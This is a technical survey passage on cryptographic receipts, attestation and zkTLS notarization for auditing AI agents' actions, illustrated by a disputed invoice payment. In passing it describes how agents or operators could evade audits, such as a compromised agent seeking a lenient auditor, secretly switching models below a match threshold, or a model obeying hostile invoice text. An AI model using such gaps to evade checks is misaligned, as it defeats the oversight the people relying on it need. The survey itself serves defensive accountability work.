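
### Signatures that convince only one party

Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced designated-verifier proofs in 1996. In such a proof, the operator shows that either the operator signed the receipt or someone who knows the company's private key did. The company knows that it kept its key to itself, so it concludes that the operator signed, but nobody else can rule out that the company did.

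A simple construction, though not the original one, extends the signature equation above. The company has a private key v and a public key V = vB. The operator knows a but not v, and signs M as follows:

1. It picks c₂ and s₂ at random and computes R₂ = s₂B − c₂V. This makes s₂B = R₂ + c₂V true without any knowledge of v.
2. It picks r at random and computes R₁ = rB.
3. It computes c = H(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ A ‖ V ‖ M) and sets c₁ = c − c₂.
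4. It computes s₁ = r + c₁a, as in an ordinary signature.

The checker confirms that s₁B = R₁ + c₁A, that s₂B = R₂ + c₂V, and that c₁ + c₂ equals the hash. The signer can choose either c₁ or c₂ in advance, but the hash then determines the other, so the signer needs at least one of the private keys.

The company can follow the same steps with the roles swapped, using v to sign "requested 420 euros" itself. The result looks exactly like something the operator might have produced, so a receipt can't convince a third party that the operator signed it. A court that receives it learns only that one of the two parties wrote it, as with the MAC receipts. Unlike with a MAC, though, the two parties don't have to share a secret key first.

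The protection has some gaps. Someone who intercepts the signature as it leaves the operator's server knows that the company did not write it, so the operator should encrypt it for the company. Outsiders may also believe a reputable verifier, such as a large audit firm, that says it did not forge the evidence. Babel and Sedlmeir reply that such a firm would quickly lose its reputation if people learned that it forwards confidential proofs. That seems plausible for an audit firm but less so for an employee who leaks the proofs anonymously.

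The same trick works for zero-knowledge proofs and adds fairly little computation. Anyone can normally check a zk-SNARK, so to restrict a proof to one verifier, Babel and Sedlmeir built one that proves "either I hold a valid credential, or I know the verifier's private key". This added 4,219 constraints, the equations that make up the statement. Proving that a home lies inside a region with 50 corners adds 16,650, which they estimate takes less than a second on a high-end phone.

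### A proof for one auditor

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a designated-verifier SNARK for auditing whether an agent used the model it claims to use. One way to check is to rerun that model on the recorded input and compare the two outputs, but this normally reveals the input and outputs to the auditor, and they may contain business secrets.

In Zhou's protocol, the agent or a trusted replay service runs the model again. The prover then shows that the original and new outputs have the same character in at least a threshold share of positions. The auditor learns that the outputs match closely enough without seeing either one. The prover makes the proof with one auditor's public key, and only that auditor can check it, using the matching private key. Zhou restricts the proof this way so that a compromised agent can't look around for a lenient auditor and nobody can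 use the proof as evidence elsewhere.

Zhou acknowledges that the proof does not show which model produced the second output, so the auditor has to trust the replay service. The printed statement also covers only the two texts and the threshold. Nothing in it ties the first text to the agent's log, so a dishonest prover could copy any text and prove that the copies match. Adding a hash of the logged output to the statement would provide that link, but the proof would take longer to produce.

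The threshold for ordinary prose is also a problem, because an agent that secretly used another model might pass. Zhou sets it at 0.10 because even the same model words its answers differently from one run to the next. But in Zhou's tests of nine models, outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average, which is above the threshold, although Zhou describes it as well below. The threshold for code is much stricter, at 0.98.

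The design is still a useful example because it hides the data and restricts who can check the proof. An ordinary zk-SNARK also hides the data, but anyone can check its proof. Someone who asks for a "zero-knowledge" audit trail therefore has to say who should be able to verify it.

### Who needs to check, and what the law requires

The supplier mainly wants to know whether the money arrived, and its own bank account will show that. An accountant auditing the company can agree in advance to be the designated verifier, if readers of the audit report are willing to rely on the accountant's word. A court is harder to plan for because, when the agent pays the invoice, nobody knows which court might later need the evidence. The opposing side will also want to repeat the check. Signature receipts suit a court case better, but they aren't legally required to win one, since a court can also weigh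 bank statements, ordinary logs and testimony.

Regulators might also use receipts. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The high-risk category probably includes an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that only pays a company's invoices.

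Neither article mentions signatures, hash chains or zero-knowledge proofs. The duty is to record events and keep the logs, and an ordinary log with sensible access controls could plausibly meet it. Sahu also reads the Act as prescribing no common, tamper-resistant record format, but goes too far in arguing that a format only its author can check cannot satisfy the Act. A regulator might trust signed logs more, but the Act does not require them.

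*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) maps individual receipt fields to Articles 12 and 26, the EU's resilience rules for financial firms and several American frameworks. The mapping may help a company organize its records. But the document is another individual Internet-Draft, and a company that follows it has no assurance that a regulator will accept the result.

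## Who should sign the receipt, and who must then be trusted?

If the operator holds the signing key, the company in the invoice example can show a court what the operator recorded, but not that the record was true. Other parties could sign instead, and each observes a different part of the payment.

| Signer | What the signer observes | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The request it sends and the answer it receives | Any field, if the operator controls the machine |
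| A gateway between the agent and the bank | The calls routed through it and the rule it applied to each | Any field, if the operator runs the gateway |
| The bank | The request that arrived and what the bank did with it | The bank's account of either |
| Software in protected hardware | Whatever passes through that software | False data from outside, and mistakes caused by bugs |

### When the operator's side signs

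Signet, an open-source tool, gives each agent its own Ed25519 key and signs every tool call. According to its documentation, Prismer-AI's *signet*, the basic receipt shows that the key signed an intent to call a given tool with given parameters at a given time. It does not show that the service carried out the call, or that the owner named in the receipt controls the key.

Ordinary software running alongside the language model computes the signature, and the model never needs access to the key, so it is a little misleading to say that the agent signs. By default, Signet keeps the key in a folder on the same machine, so the machine's operator can sign "requested 240 euros" at any time.

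The signature may also cover less than a reader expects. With OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, Signet signs only the tool's name, because the toolkit does not yet pass on the call's arguments. A receipt for "send_payment" would match a payment of any amount.

A Signet receipt can include a delegation signed by the company rather than the operator, which states that the agent may use certain tools until a certain time. The operator can't forge the delegation, so if the company later denies having authorized the agent, the operator has good evidence against it. A delegation can also limit the number of calls or the amount spent. Prismer-AI says that the signing software enforces the limit on calls, but doesn't say the same of the spending limit.

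Many designs move the key out of the agent's process and into a gateway. In Gupta's design, a local service signs a receipt for each tool call and rejects calls that would bypass this step. Gupta concludes that the agent can't deny an action or slip a false receipt into the log. This holds for a misbehaving model, but it may not hold for a dishonest operator, who normally runs the local service too. The gateway in Farley's draft has the same weakness. It typically relays messages under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a similar program, but its "signed envelope" contains an HMAC tag, which an outsider can't check.

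Figuera describes how Pipelock, another gateway project, ranks the places where a signing key could be kept. Signing inside the agent's process is the weakest option, and signing in a separate process run by the operator is better. Having an independent third party sign would be better still, but Pipelock had not released that version when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

### Sello: the bank signs

In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that receives the call signs the receipt. He assumes that an attacker controls the agent, the operator's servers and the network between them, and can read the public log and submit anything to it. He also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

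For the invoice, Sello would work like this:

1. The company creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key. The public key goes into the authorization token, a signed credential that lets the agent use the bank's API.
2. The agent sends the payment request with the token. The bank checks the token issuer's signature and reads the company's public key from the token.
3. The bank makes or refuses the payment. It then writes a receipt body with the type of action, hashes of the request and the answer, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
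4. The bank encrypts the body with the company's public key.
5. The bank adds a short readable header and signs the header and the encrypted body with its own Ed25519 key.
6. The bank submits the signed receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a Merkle proof that the receipt is in the log.
7. The company hashes its copy of the token and searches the log for receipts with that hash. It checks the log's proof and the bank's signature, then decrypts the body.

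Figuera says the protocol combines four properties: the service signs the receipt, only the owner can read its contents, a public log holds it, and the owner can find it without the operator's help. He argues that each property depends on the others. If the bank published signed receipts without encrypting them, anyone could read the company's payments. If it encrypted them but kept them in a private log, the company would have to trust whoever ran that log.

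The company's key is in the token because the bank has no other way to know who owns the agent. If the agent sent a key with each request, a dishonest operator could send its own, and the company could not read the receipts. The issuer's signature on the token prevents this swap, but only if the issuer is honest. Figuera lists the keys that the attacker lacks, but the issuer's key is not among them. An operator that issued the tokens could put its own encryption key in one, so the company should get the token from the bank or issue it itself.

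The encryption uses the same kind of curve arithmetic as the signatures. Let v be the company's private key and V = vB its public key. The bank picks a one-time secret e, derives a message key from the point eV, and sends E = eB with the encrypted body. The company can compute the same point, because vE = veB = eV. An outsider sees only E and V and has no known feasible way to compute the point from them.

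Decryption also fails if anyone has changed the header, which identifies the bank's signing key. Without this check, another service could remove the bank's signature, sign the same encrypted body and appear to have handled the payment.

### Why the log's clock decides

If a thief copies the bank's signing key on Tuesday and the bank revokes it on Friday, the thief can still sign forged receipts and, as with Farley's format, backdate them to Monday.

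Sello therefore applies a revocation based on when the log added the receipt and ignores the signer's date. If the log adds the forgery on Saturday, the company rejects it, whatever date is on it. Genuine receipts that the log added before the revocation remain valid, but in Farley's format the theft would cast doubt on them too.

Forgeries that the thief logged between Tuesday and Friday are harder to deal with. The bank could set the revocation time back to Tuesday, but the company would then also reject the bank's genuine receipts from those days. Figuera also suggests that services submit receipts in the background, after they have answered the agent, so a genuine receipt still waiting to be submitted on Friday would fail too. And since owners may reuse their copy of the list of service keys for up to 24 hours, they could probably learn of a revocation a day late.

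### Opening a receipt for a court

Anyone can check the bank's signature on a Sello receipt because the bank signs the encrypted form. The header shows the hash of the agent's token and which service signed. A competitor who read the log could count how often one token appeared with the bank's key, but could not see the amounts.

A court would need to see the receipt's contents, but Figuera does not explain how the company should reveal them. The company could hand over its private key v, but the court could then read every receipt that any service had ever encrypted to the company. If the company handed over only the decrypted text, the court's expert couldn't tell whether it matched the encrypted body. To check by repeating the encryption, the expert would need the bank's one-time secret e, which the company never had.

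The company can instead give the expert the message key for that one receipt, to decrypt the body that the bank signed. If the bank encrypted the body honestly, the company can't feasibly find a different key that passes the encryption's built-in integrity check, so it can't pass off another text as the original. The other receipts stay secret because each has its own message key.

Even then, the expert sees only "success" and two hashes. To confirm that the payment was for 420 euros, the expert needs the company to produce the payment request, so that its hash can be compared with the one in the receipt. The company may not have the request, because the operator's agent wrote it. If the amount is the only unknown part, the company can recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. It would be simpler for the bank to put the amount and payee in the optional fields that Sello allows.

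The company must also show the token to connect the receipt to this agent. It should wait until the token has expired, since someone who obtained a live token might be able to use it at the bank. Even an expired token lets its holder find all the receipts linked to it, but not read them.

Figuera sketches an easier route for regulators, in which the service encrypts each receipt to a regulator's key as well as the owner's. The regulator could then read receipts without the owner's cooperation. He has not built this, and it would not help a court whose involvement nobody foresaw when the agent paid the invoice.

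### What the service can still get wrong

A bank that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, and nothing in the receipt will reveal this. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. An agent that books a trip might leave receipts with an airline, a hotel and a card company. But the bank may be the only service that sees an invoice payment, so an honest email provider couldn't contradict the bank's receipt. The supplier's account statement would be more useful here than another Sello receipt.

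A service can also sign the same event twice. The encryption is different each time, so the two receipts look unrelated until the company decrypts them. Figuera tells owners to count receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action type and hashes and are timed to the same second. However, the service sets the time, so it can give the copy a later second and make one payment look like two. Conversely, if the agent really pays 240 euros twice in the same second, and the bank's answers contain no transaction number, the company will count only one payment.

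If the company loses its private key, it can never read its old receipts again, because the current version has no way to recover the key. The company also relies on a file, signed by a central operator, that lists each service's public key. Whoever controls that file could list a false key under the bank's name. Figuera calls the file a stopgap and expects a later version to replace it.

The largest obstacle is that no service issued Sello receipts when Figuera wrote the paper. He says services have no reason to, even though the cryptography takes under half a millisecond per call. He thinks this could change if regulators required receipts, if agent payment systems settled only with services that issued them, or if customers paid more for such services. A bank might also hesitate to give every customer a signed statement that the customer could use against it. Until services take part,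 Sello can't help the company with its invoice.

### Checking the comparison with other projects

Figuera scores Sello and seven other systems on his four properties. The table shows his scores for the first three and the signer he describes for each system. He credits only Sello with the fourth, the owner's ability to find receipts with the token.

| System | Signer | Service signs | Encrypted to owner | Public log |
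|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent platform | No | No | No |
| Signet, version 0.10 | The agent's side, with optional signing by the server | No | Partly | No |
| Pipelock | A separate process run by the operator | No | No | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | No | No | No |
| Farley's draft | Whoever runs the gateway | No | No | No |
| AgentROA | The operator's outbound gateway | No | No | Yes |
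| Attested Intelligence | The operator's gateway | No | No | Partly |
| Sello | The service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first "no" for Signet in the table should be "optional". It contradicts Figuera's own text, which says that since version 0.4 a server can hold its own Ed25519 key and sign its responses. Prismer-AI's documentation confirms this. An older description, *Signet*, covers signing only by the agent's side, so "no" would fit that version, but the table names version 0.10.

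Anyone checking a Signet receipt with a server signature has to find out who holds the key behind it, because that signature may not come from an independent party. Prismer-AI recommends server signatures "when you control both sides", and in that case both signatures come from the same party. Signet can also run as a gateway in front of an unmodified server. The gateway then creates a "server" key itself, so the receipt carries two signatures although the actual server has signed nothing.

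If the bank does run the software with its own key, the combined receipt improves on Sello's by also showing what the agent's side signed. A Sello receipt contains only the bank's statement of what arrived. *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, by willamhou, gives the example of an agent that claims to have ordered at a price of 100 when the server may have received 10,000. The agent's side signs the request, and the server checks that signature and the parameters before it acts, then signs its response together with the agent's receipt. In the invoice dispute, a combined receipt for 420 euros would show that a request for 420 was signed with the operator's key, so the operator could no longer blame someone at the company for raising the amount. The bank can still sign a false response, however, so willamhou goes too far in claiming that the signatures show who is right.

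Other scores in the table also look uneven. AgentROA gets a "yes" for the public log because its receipts are meant for one, while Signet gets a "no" for server signing that it already offers. Farley's August draft suggests a public log as an option, so its "no" is now slightly out of date. Sello's "yes" for finding receipts is generous, since Figuera admits that its reference log, Rekor, may not support searches by token hash without extra software. He also measured Sello with a simulated log. His main conclusion still holds after these corrections, because none of the other seven systems combines all four properties.

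### Protected hardware

If the bank won't sign, the operator can run the signing software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the operator's other software can't read or change. AMD's version encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't access it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

When the protected software starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement. In a typical design, the software creates a signing key inside the protected area and gives the public half to the processor. The processor signs the measurement and the public key with its own secret key, for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate. A checker can then accept receipts signed with the new key as coming from software with that measurement. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* calls signed measurements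 evidence. They identify the software that the processor loaded, but the checker must still decide whether that software deserves trust.

*TRACE* is an open specification for recording such evidence about AI agents. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance. Version 0.1 supports protected hardware from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, but it is a developer preview and may still change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many companies use it.

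A TRACE record contains the measurement, a hash of the policy in force, the model's name and a hash of its weights, the class of data involved, and a hash and count of the agent's tool calls. The processor's signature directly authenticates only the measurement and the data signed with it. The protected software fills in much of the rest. For example, the sample record gives a hash for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator using this model through Anthropic's API doesn't have the weights, so it could only copy a hash that someone else supplied. The sample's issue time is also in June 2025, while the address of its log entry contains a date in June 2026. The sample is only an illustration, but a processor would still sign a measurement of software that made this mistake.

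The specification's example software, AgenTrust's *cMCP*, is a gateway that can run inside protected hardware. According to its package description, an ordinary gateway can't guarantee that the policy on disk is the one that ran. With cMCP, the hardware's statement includes a hash of the policy before the gateway handles any calls. The company could compare this hash with its own copy of the rules, as it could with the policy digest in Farley's receipts, but with cMCP the operator can't show the company one policy and run another.

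This takes a good deal of power away from the operator, but the company now has to trust others:

- The manufacturer must keep its certification keys safe and build processors that work as promised.
- Someone must confirm that the measurement belongs to the published gateway and not to an altered copy. The company can build the gateway from its source code and compare the result, or rely on the firm that built it.
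- The sample record also includes a verdict from a separate verification service. If the company accepts this verdict without repeating the check, it trusts that service too.

Genuine, unmodified software can still produce a wrong record. A bug in the gateway might let through a payment of 5,000 euros without changing the measurement. The gateway will also apply a badly written rule exactly as written. If the model obeys hostile text in an invoice and the payee is on the approved list, the payment passes. The bank's answer is safe from the operator only if the encrypted connection to the bank ends inside the protected area. If it ends in the operator's ordinary software, the operator can change "refused" to "accepted" before the gateway sees it.

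The measurement also describes the software only as it was at startup, so it doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the running gateway through a flaw. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* proposes a common architecture for repeated checks during operation, an area it describes as largely undefined.

Mboizi (2026) writes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE records can show that certain software ran under recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. This is more cautious than the claim by OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who told Infosecurity Magazine that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". Mboizi adds that the project's own documentation excludes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from indirect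 signs such as timing or memory activity.

Physical attacks are a particular concern when the operator owns the servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, mentions a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard type. An attacker who used such a device to extract a processor's signing key could sign a measurement for software that never ran, and every later check would pass. The company in the invoice example could require the operator to rent its servers from a large cloud provider, so that the operator's staff can't physically reach the machines, but the company would then have to trust the provider to keep them out.

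## Can an agent prove what a server said if the server signs nothing?

The bank in the invoice example probably issues no receipts, but the operator's runtime already connects to it over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. TLS lets the runtime verify that "accepted 240 euros" came from the bank and wasn't changed on the way. A saved copy of the encrypted session would not prove this to the company, because the operator could have written the bank's side of it. Techniques called zkTLS and web proofs address this by having a second party take part in the connection while it is open.

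### Why a saved session convinces nobody

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the bank signs a one-time public value with its private key. The runtime checks that signature with the bank's certificate. The two sides then derive shared secret keys and use them to encrypt and tag every later message. The bank's signature covers only the handshake, which ends before any payment messages are sent.

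The operator therefore has the same keys as the bank. It can write "accepted 240 euros", encrypt and tag the message, and put it into the saved session, where every tag will pass. The web's own security protocol thus has the same problem that made the two MAC receipts useless in court. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), an article by the open-source zkTLS project TLSNotary, compares a session that one party recorded alone to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone could have edited.

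Adding a zero-knowledge proof afterwards doesn't help. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes such a scheme to show why it fails. The operator keeps the encrypted messages and proves that it knows keys under which they decrypt to "accepted" with valid tags. That statement is also true of messages the operator encrypted itself, so the proof would pass on a forged session.

### Splitting the client's keys

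DECO withholds part of the key from the operator until the operator can no longer change the record. Suppose the company is the verifier, and let B again be the fixed curve point that everyone knows.

1. The bank picks a one-time secret x and sends the signed value X = xB. The operator forwards it, so the company can also check the signature and certificate.
2. The company picks a secret q and sends Q = qB to the operator. The operator picks a secret p, computes P = pB and sends the bank P + Q. To the bank, this looks like the public value of one ordinary client.
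3. The bank computes the point x(P + Q). The operator can compute only pX and the company only qX. These add up to the bank's point, because pX + qX = x(pB + qB).
4. The operator and the company turn their two shares into session keys by secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the simplest variant, the operator gets the whole encryption key but only a share of the MAC key.
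5. They jointly compute the tag for the payment request, and the operator encrypts the request and sends it.
6. The bank's encrypted answer arrives. The operator sends the encrypted messages and its own key share to the company, which commits it to them.
7. Only now does the company reveal its share of the MAC key. The operator can check the bank's tag, but it is too late to forge one.

Joint computation is slow, so DECO keeps most of the request out of it. The operator and the company jointly compute the state of HMAC's inner hash after it has processed the key. The operator receives this state and continues hashing the request alone. The state does not reveal the key, and the operator still needs the company to finish the tag because the outer hash also uses the key. The amount of joint computation therefore stays about the same however long the request is.

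With AES-GCM, another common TLS mode, the operator must also commit to its key share before it sees the company's. AES-GCM uses one key for both encryption and tags, and someone who knows that key can find a second key that decrypts the same message to different text and still passes the tag check.

TLSNotary's protocol uses the same basic idea. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) reports that the two parties also decrypt the server's responses jointly, but only the client sees the text. The other party reveals its key share after the connection closes.

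The bank does not have to cooperate or even know about the proof. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the connection looks like any other to the server, although unusual timing might reveal that TLSNotary is in use. Zhang and colleagues warn that exporting data this way can breach a website's terms of service.

### Revealing part of the answer

The bank's answer may contain account numbers, and the request contains the operator's access token. The operator can reveal just the amount and status and prove that they belong to the committed session. The operator can also hide the amount and prove only that it is at most 500 euros.

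An excerpt that the server really sent can still mislead. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Bob has less than $1,000 in his bank account but wants to prove that he has more. He sends the bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, then opens his pending messages in the same session. The bank's server sends the text back to him, and he reveals only those characters. An operator could likewise write "status: accepted" in the reference field of a payment that the bank refuses, then reveal that field when the bank's server sends it back.

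DECO therefore also has the prover show where the excerpt appeared in the server's answer. Checking the structure of the whole answer in zero knowledge would take a lot of computation, so the prover finds the relevant part on its own machine and proves a shorter statement about it. If the name "status" can appear only once as a field in the bank's format, the prover only has to prove that the excerpt is a complete field with that name. The verifier needs to know the format in advance, and a careless rule for one bank's format would again let the prover use an excerpt misleadingly.

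### Who ends up convinced

If the company takes part in the session, it doesn't have to rely on anyone else to watch it. But the company is then a designated verifier, which means the proof is convincing only to the company. A court could not rule out that the operator and the company made up the session together, and a court that hears the case a year later can't have taken part in the session itself. The company must also be online for every call.

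A notary can take the company's place. It holds the second key share during the session and then signs commitments to what the operator and the server exchanged. The operator can later open parts of these commitments to anyone who has the notary's public key. The evidence also includes the server's one-time key, so the checker can use the bank's certificate to confirm which server the operator connected to. TLSNotary says the notary sees when the session took place, the length of the messages and the number of exchanges, but not the messages' contents or the server's name.

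The notary's signature makes the evidence transferable, but it adds a party to trust. Kalka and Kirejczyk write that the checker "must absolutely trust the Notary". A checker who wasn't in the session can rely only on the notary's statement that it took place.

A zero-knowledge proof built on notarized data also depends on the notary's honesty. Suppose the operator publishes a SNARK for the statement "I know an answer that matches the commitment signed by this notary, and the amount in it is at most 500 euros". Anyone can check the proof, and so can a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. But if the notary signed a commitment to an invented answer, the proof still passes. The same is true of zkAgent where it uses zkTLS. According to TLSNotary, the mathematics guarantees that the excerpt matches the commitment and that the rest stays hidden, but it can't guarantee to an outsider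 that somebody honest watched the session.

### When the notary cheats

A notary that colludes with the operator can hand over its key share early, which lets the operator forge the bank's answer. It can also skip the connection and sign whatever the operator sends. A later checker could not detect either fraud. The company should therefore choose the notary, or at least refuse one that the operator runs.

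TLSNotary suggests requiring signed statements from several independent notaries, such as three out of five, so that the operator would have to corrupt three of them. But each notary needs its own session with the server, so having five notaries witness the payment request itself would mean paying five times. Zhang and colleagues note that for most uses the request should be safe to repeat. The operator could make the payment once and then ask the bank for the transaction's status five times, with a different notary each time.

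An operator who forgot to notarize Monday's payment can use the same method. The operator can't notarize Monday's session on Friday, but can open a new session and notarize the payment's entry in the bank's transaction list.

Some projects require notaries to deposit money that they lose if they misbehave. These projects need a reliable way to tell who misbehaved. Opacity, which develops such a system, describes a case where a value changes partway through a series of checks. The last four notaries then disagree with the first six and may lose their deposits, although all ten were honest. This is less of a problem for a settled payment than for a share price, because the payment's amount shouldn't change between checks.

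A third idea is to split the notary's role among several parties, so that none can sign alone. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way to run a notary, but the TLSNotary project says it isn't practical yet. *VET Your Agent* also suggests running the notary in protected hardware, which again requires trusting the manufacturers, as discussed in the previous section.

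### A trading agent with notarized decisions

Grigor and colleagues' framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), is meant for people who trust the outside services an agent calls but don't trust the agent's operator. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof a checker should expect for each. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so changing the model or the notary changes the identifier.

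For a notarized model call, the checker verifies the notary's signature, confirms that the request follows the template named in the identity document, and uses a fixed rule to extract the decision from the model's answer. It then compares this decision with the one the agent claims it made.

VeriTrade, a trading agent built to test this approach, gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and places orders on CoW Swap, a cryptocurrency exchange. It uses TLSNotary's software to notarize its calls to Claude because they contain an access key and possibly private prompts. For the public market data, it uses a simpler method, a relay in protected hardware that reads the traffic and signs it. The paper describes no proof for the exchange's handling of the order.

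A notarized decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs. Sending the model calls through the relay as well reduced this to 4.2 seconds. The design still uses the notary for these calls because a breach of the relay's hardware would expose the prompts, whereas the notary never sees them. The extra 1.6 seconds matters little for an agent that trades only occasionally.

For the invoice, such a proof would let the company check that Anthropic's server returned the request to pay 240 euros, in answer to a prompt that named the advertised model. This would answer one of the company's original doubts, because the operator could no longer quietly use a cheaper model for that decision. Anthropic could still substitute one, since the proof shows only what its server sent. An intermediary weakens the evidence further. In their benchmark, Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a service called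 RedPill, so a notarized session would show what RedPill returned, and the checker would have to trust that RedPill had asked OpenAI.

The operator can also present an old proof as new, because VET has no protection against replay. Including the invoice number in the request would at least stop the operator from reusing last month's decision for this month's invoice.

### How long notarizing takes

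The benchmark used 500-byte requests and 1 KB answers. The table gives average times in seconds, with the ratio to a direct call in brackets.

| Model | Direct call | Relay in protected hardware | Notarized, 1st message | Notarized, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 (1.51×) | 7.30 (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 (1.37×) | 6.61 (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 (1.16×) | 8.86 (1.93×) |
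| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 (1.77×) | 5.94 (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 (1.77×) | 6.03 (6.70×) |

These models are no longer new, but that matters little because the time notarizing takes depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model. With a slower model, the overhead is a smaller share of the total time.

Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically below 3×. That fits short conversations, but by the 32nd message the overhead exceeds 3× for four of the five models. Elsewhere in the paper, a single notarized call to Mistral 8B takes 2.93 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds in the table. The table probably leaves out setup, which takes about 1.5 seconds. With setup included, even the first call to this model takes more than three times as long as a direct call.

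The time grows because the agent sends the whole conversation to the model again with every request. The software must also set each session's data limit in advance, and larger sessions take longer to prepare. One long session for the whole conversation took 9.8 seconds to set up and could handle only six messages. Grigor and colleagues instead opened a new session for each message and prepared the next one while the model was still answering. This cut the initial setup to 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages. They suggest summarizing older messages to keep requests short, although the summary would need checking too.

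Running the notary in protected hardware increased the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12 percent. The extra time is worthwhile if the company trusts the hardware more than it trusts the notary's staff.

For comparison with SNARKs, they cite about 15 seconds to prove one run of LeNet-5, a network with only 61,000 parameters. They call this a time "per token", although LeNet-5 classifies images and doesn't produce tokens. More importantly, the SNARK covers the network's computation, which the notarized session doesn't. Their rough estimates put the overhead at 2 to 5 times for notarized sessions, almost nothing for a relay in protected hardware, and 100 to 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs of the computation.

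### How much data it takes

Grigor and colleagues don't report how much extra traffic their system causes. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, and their own notaries accepted 64 KB each way. An agent that sends a long contract to its model would exceed even the 64 KB limit.

TLSNotary projects that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, the prover would upload about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte it sends and 40 KB for every kilobyte it receives. A 1 KB request with a 100 KB answer would need about 39 MB. These rates suit downloading a bank statement much better than running an agent, whose requests contain long prompts. If the agent in the VET benchmark resends everything, its 32nd request is about 47 KB long and would need an upload of roughly 500 MB. The test machines had 5 Gbit/s connections and could send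 that in about a second, but a connection with 50 Mbit/s of upload would need 80 seconds.

Newer measurements also vary widely with the connection. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports 4.0 seconds on fibre and 14.9 on cable for a release that is 8 to 16 percent faster than the previous one. Xie and Wang's *Unearthing the Reality of zkTLS* finds that a method from the company Primus is up to ten times faster than other systems that split the keys. Primus hosts the benchmark's code, so an independent replication would be useful.

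TLSNotary's software is also unfinished. It supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't notarize a session with a server that accepts only TLS 1.3. PSE, the group that develops it, lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused on its roadmap and plans the first production release for the second half of 2026.

### Relaying the traffic instead

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative without the joint computation. The verifier sits between the operator and the bank, forwards the encrypted messages and keeps a copy. The operator has the full session keys, as in ordinary TLS, but it can't replace the bank's answer because the verifier received it directly from the bank. After the session, the operator proves in zero knowledge that its keys fit the recorded handshake, and the verifier checks the tags on the bank's messages. The operator can then reveal parts of the answer as before.

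Relaying the connection through the verifier makes the proof depend on the security of the verifier's network. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker who can redirect the verifier's connection to a server that impersonates the bank can fool the verifier. The verifier also learns which server the operator is using, and the bank sees a connection from the verifier's address and may block it. If a third party runs the relay, a court must trust that party not to collude with the operator, just as it must trust a notary that holds a key share.

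## How does a zero-knowledge proof cover an agent's run?

A proof of the model's computation can show the company which model wrote the request to pay 240 euros, whereas a notarized session can show only that a provider's server returned it. Making the proof requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In the invoice example, the operator makes the proof if it hosts the model itself, and otherwise the firm that supplies the model does. Below, "the provider" means whichever of them runs the model.

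### The statement

Let W be the weights, C a published commitment to them, x the prompt, r a random seed and y the output. The provider proves the statement

"I know weights W such that C commits to W and y = F(W, x, r)",

where F is the procedure that runs the model. The checker has C, x, r and y but doesn't need W. For the payment, x contains the owner's instruction and the text of the invoice, and y is "pay 240 euros to the account ending 17".

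The seed matters because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of one) at random from the likely candidates. A provider free to choose the seed r could rerun the model until it got an output it liked. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open models, prevents this by hashing a random number from the checker together with the commitment, the prompt and the settings. The provider can still refuse to answer until it receives a number it likes, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

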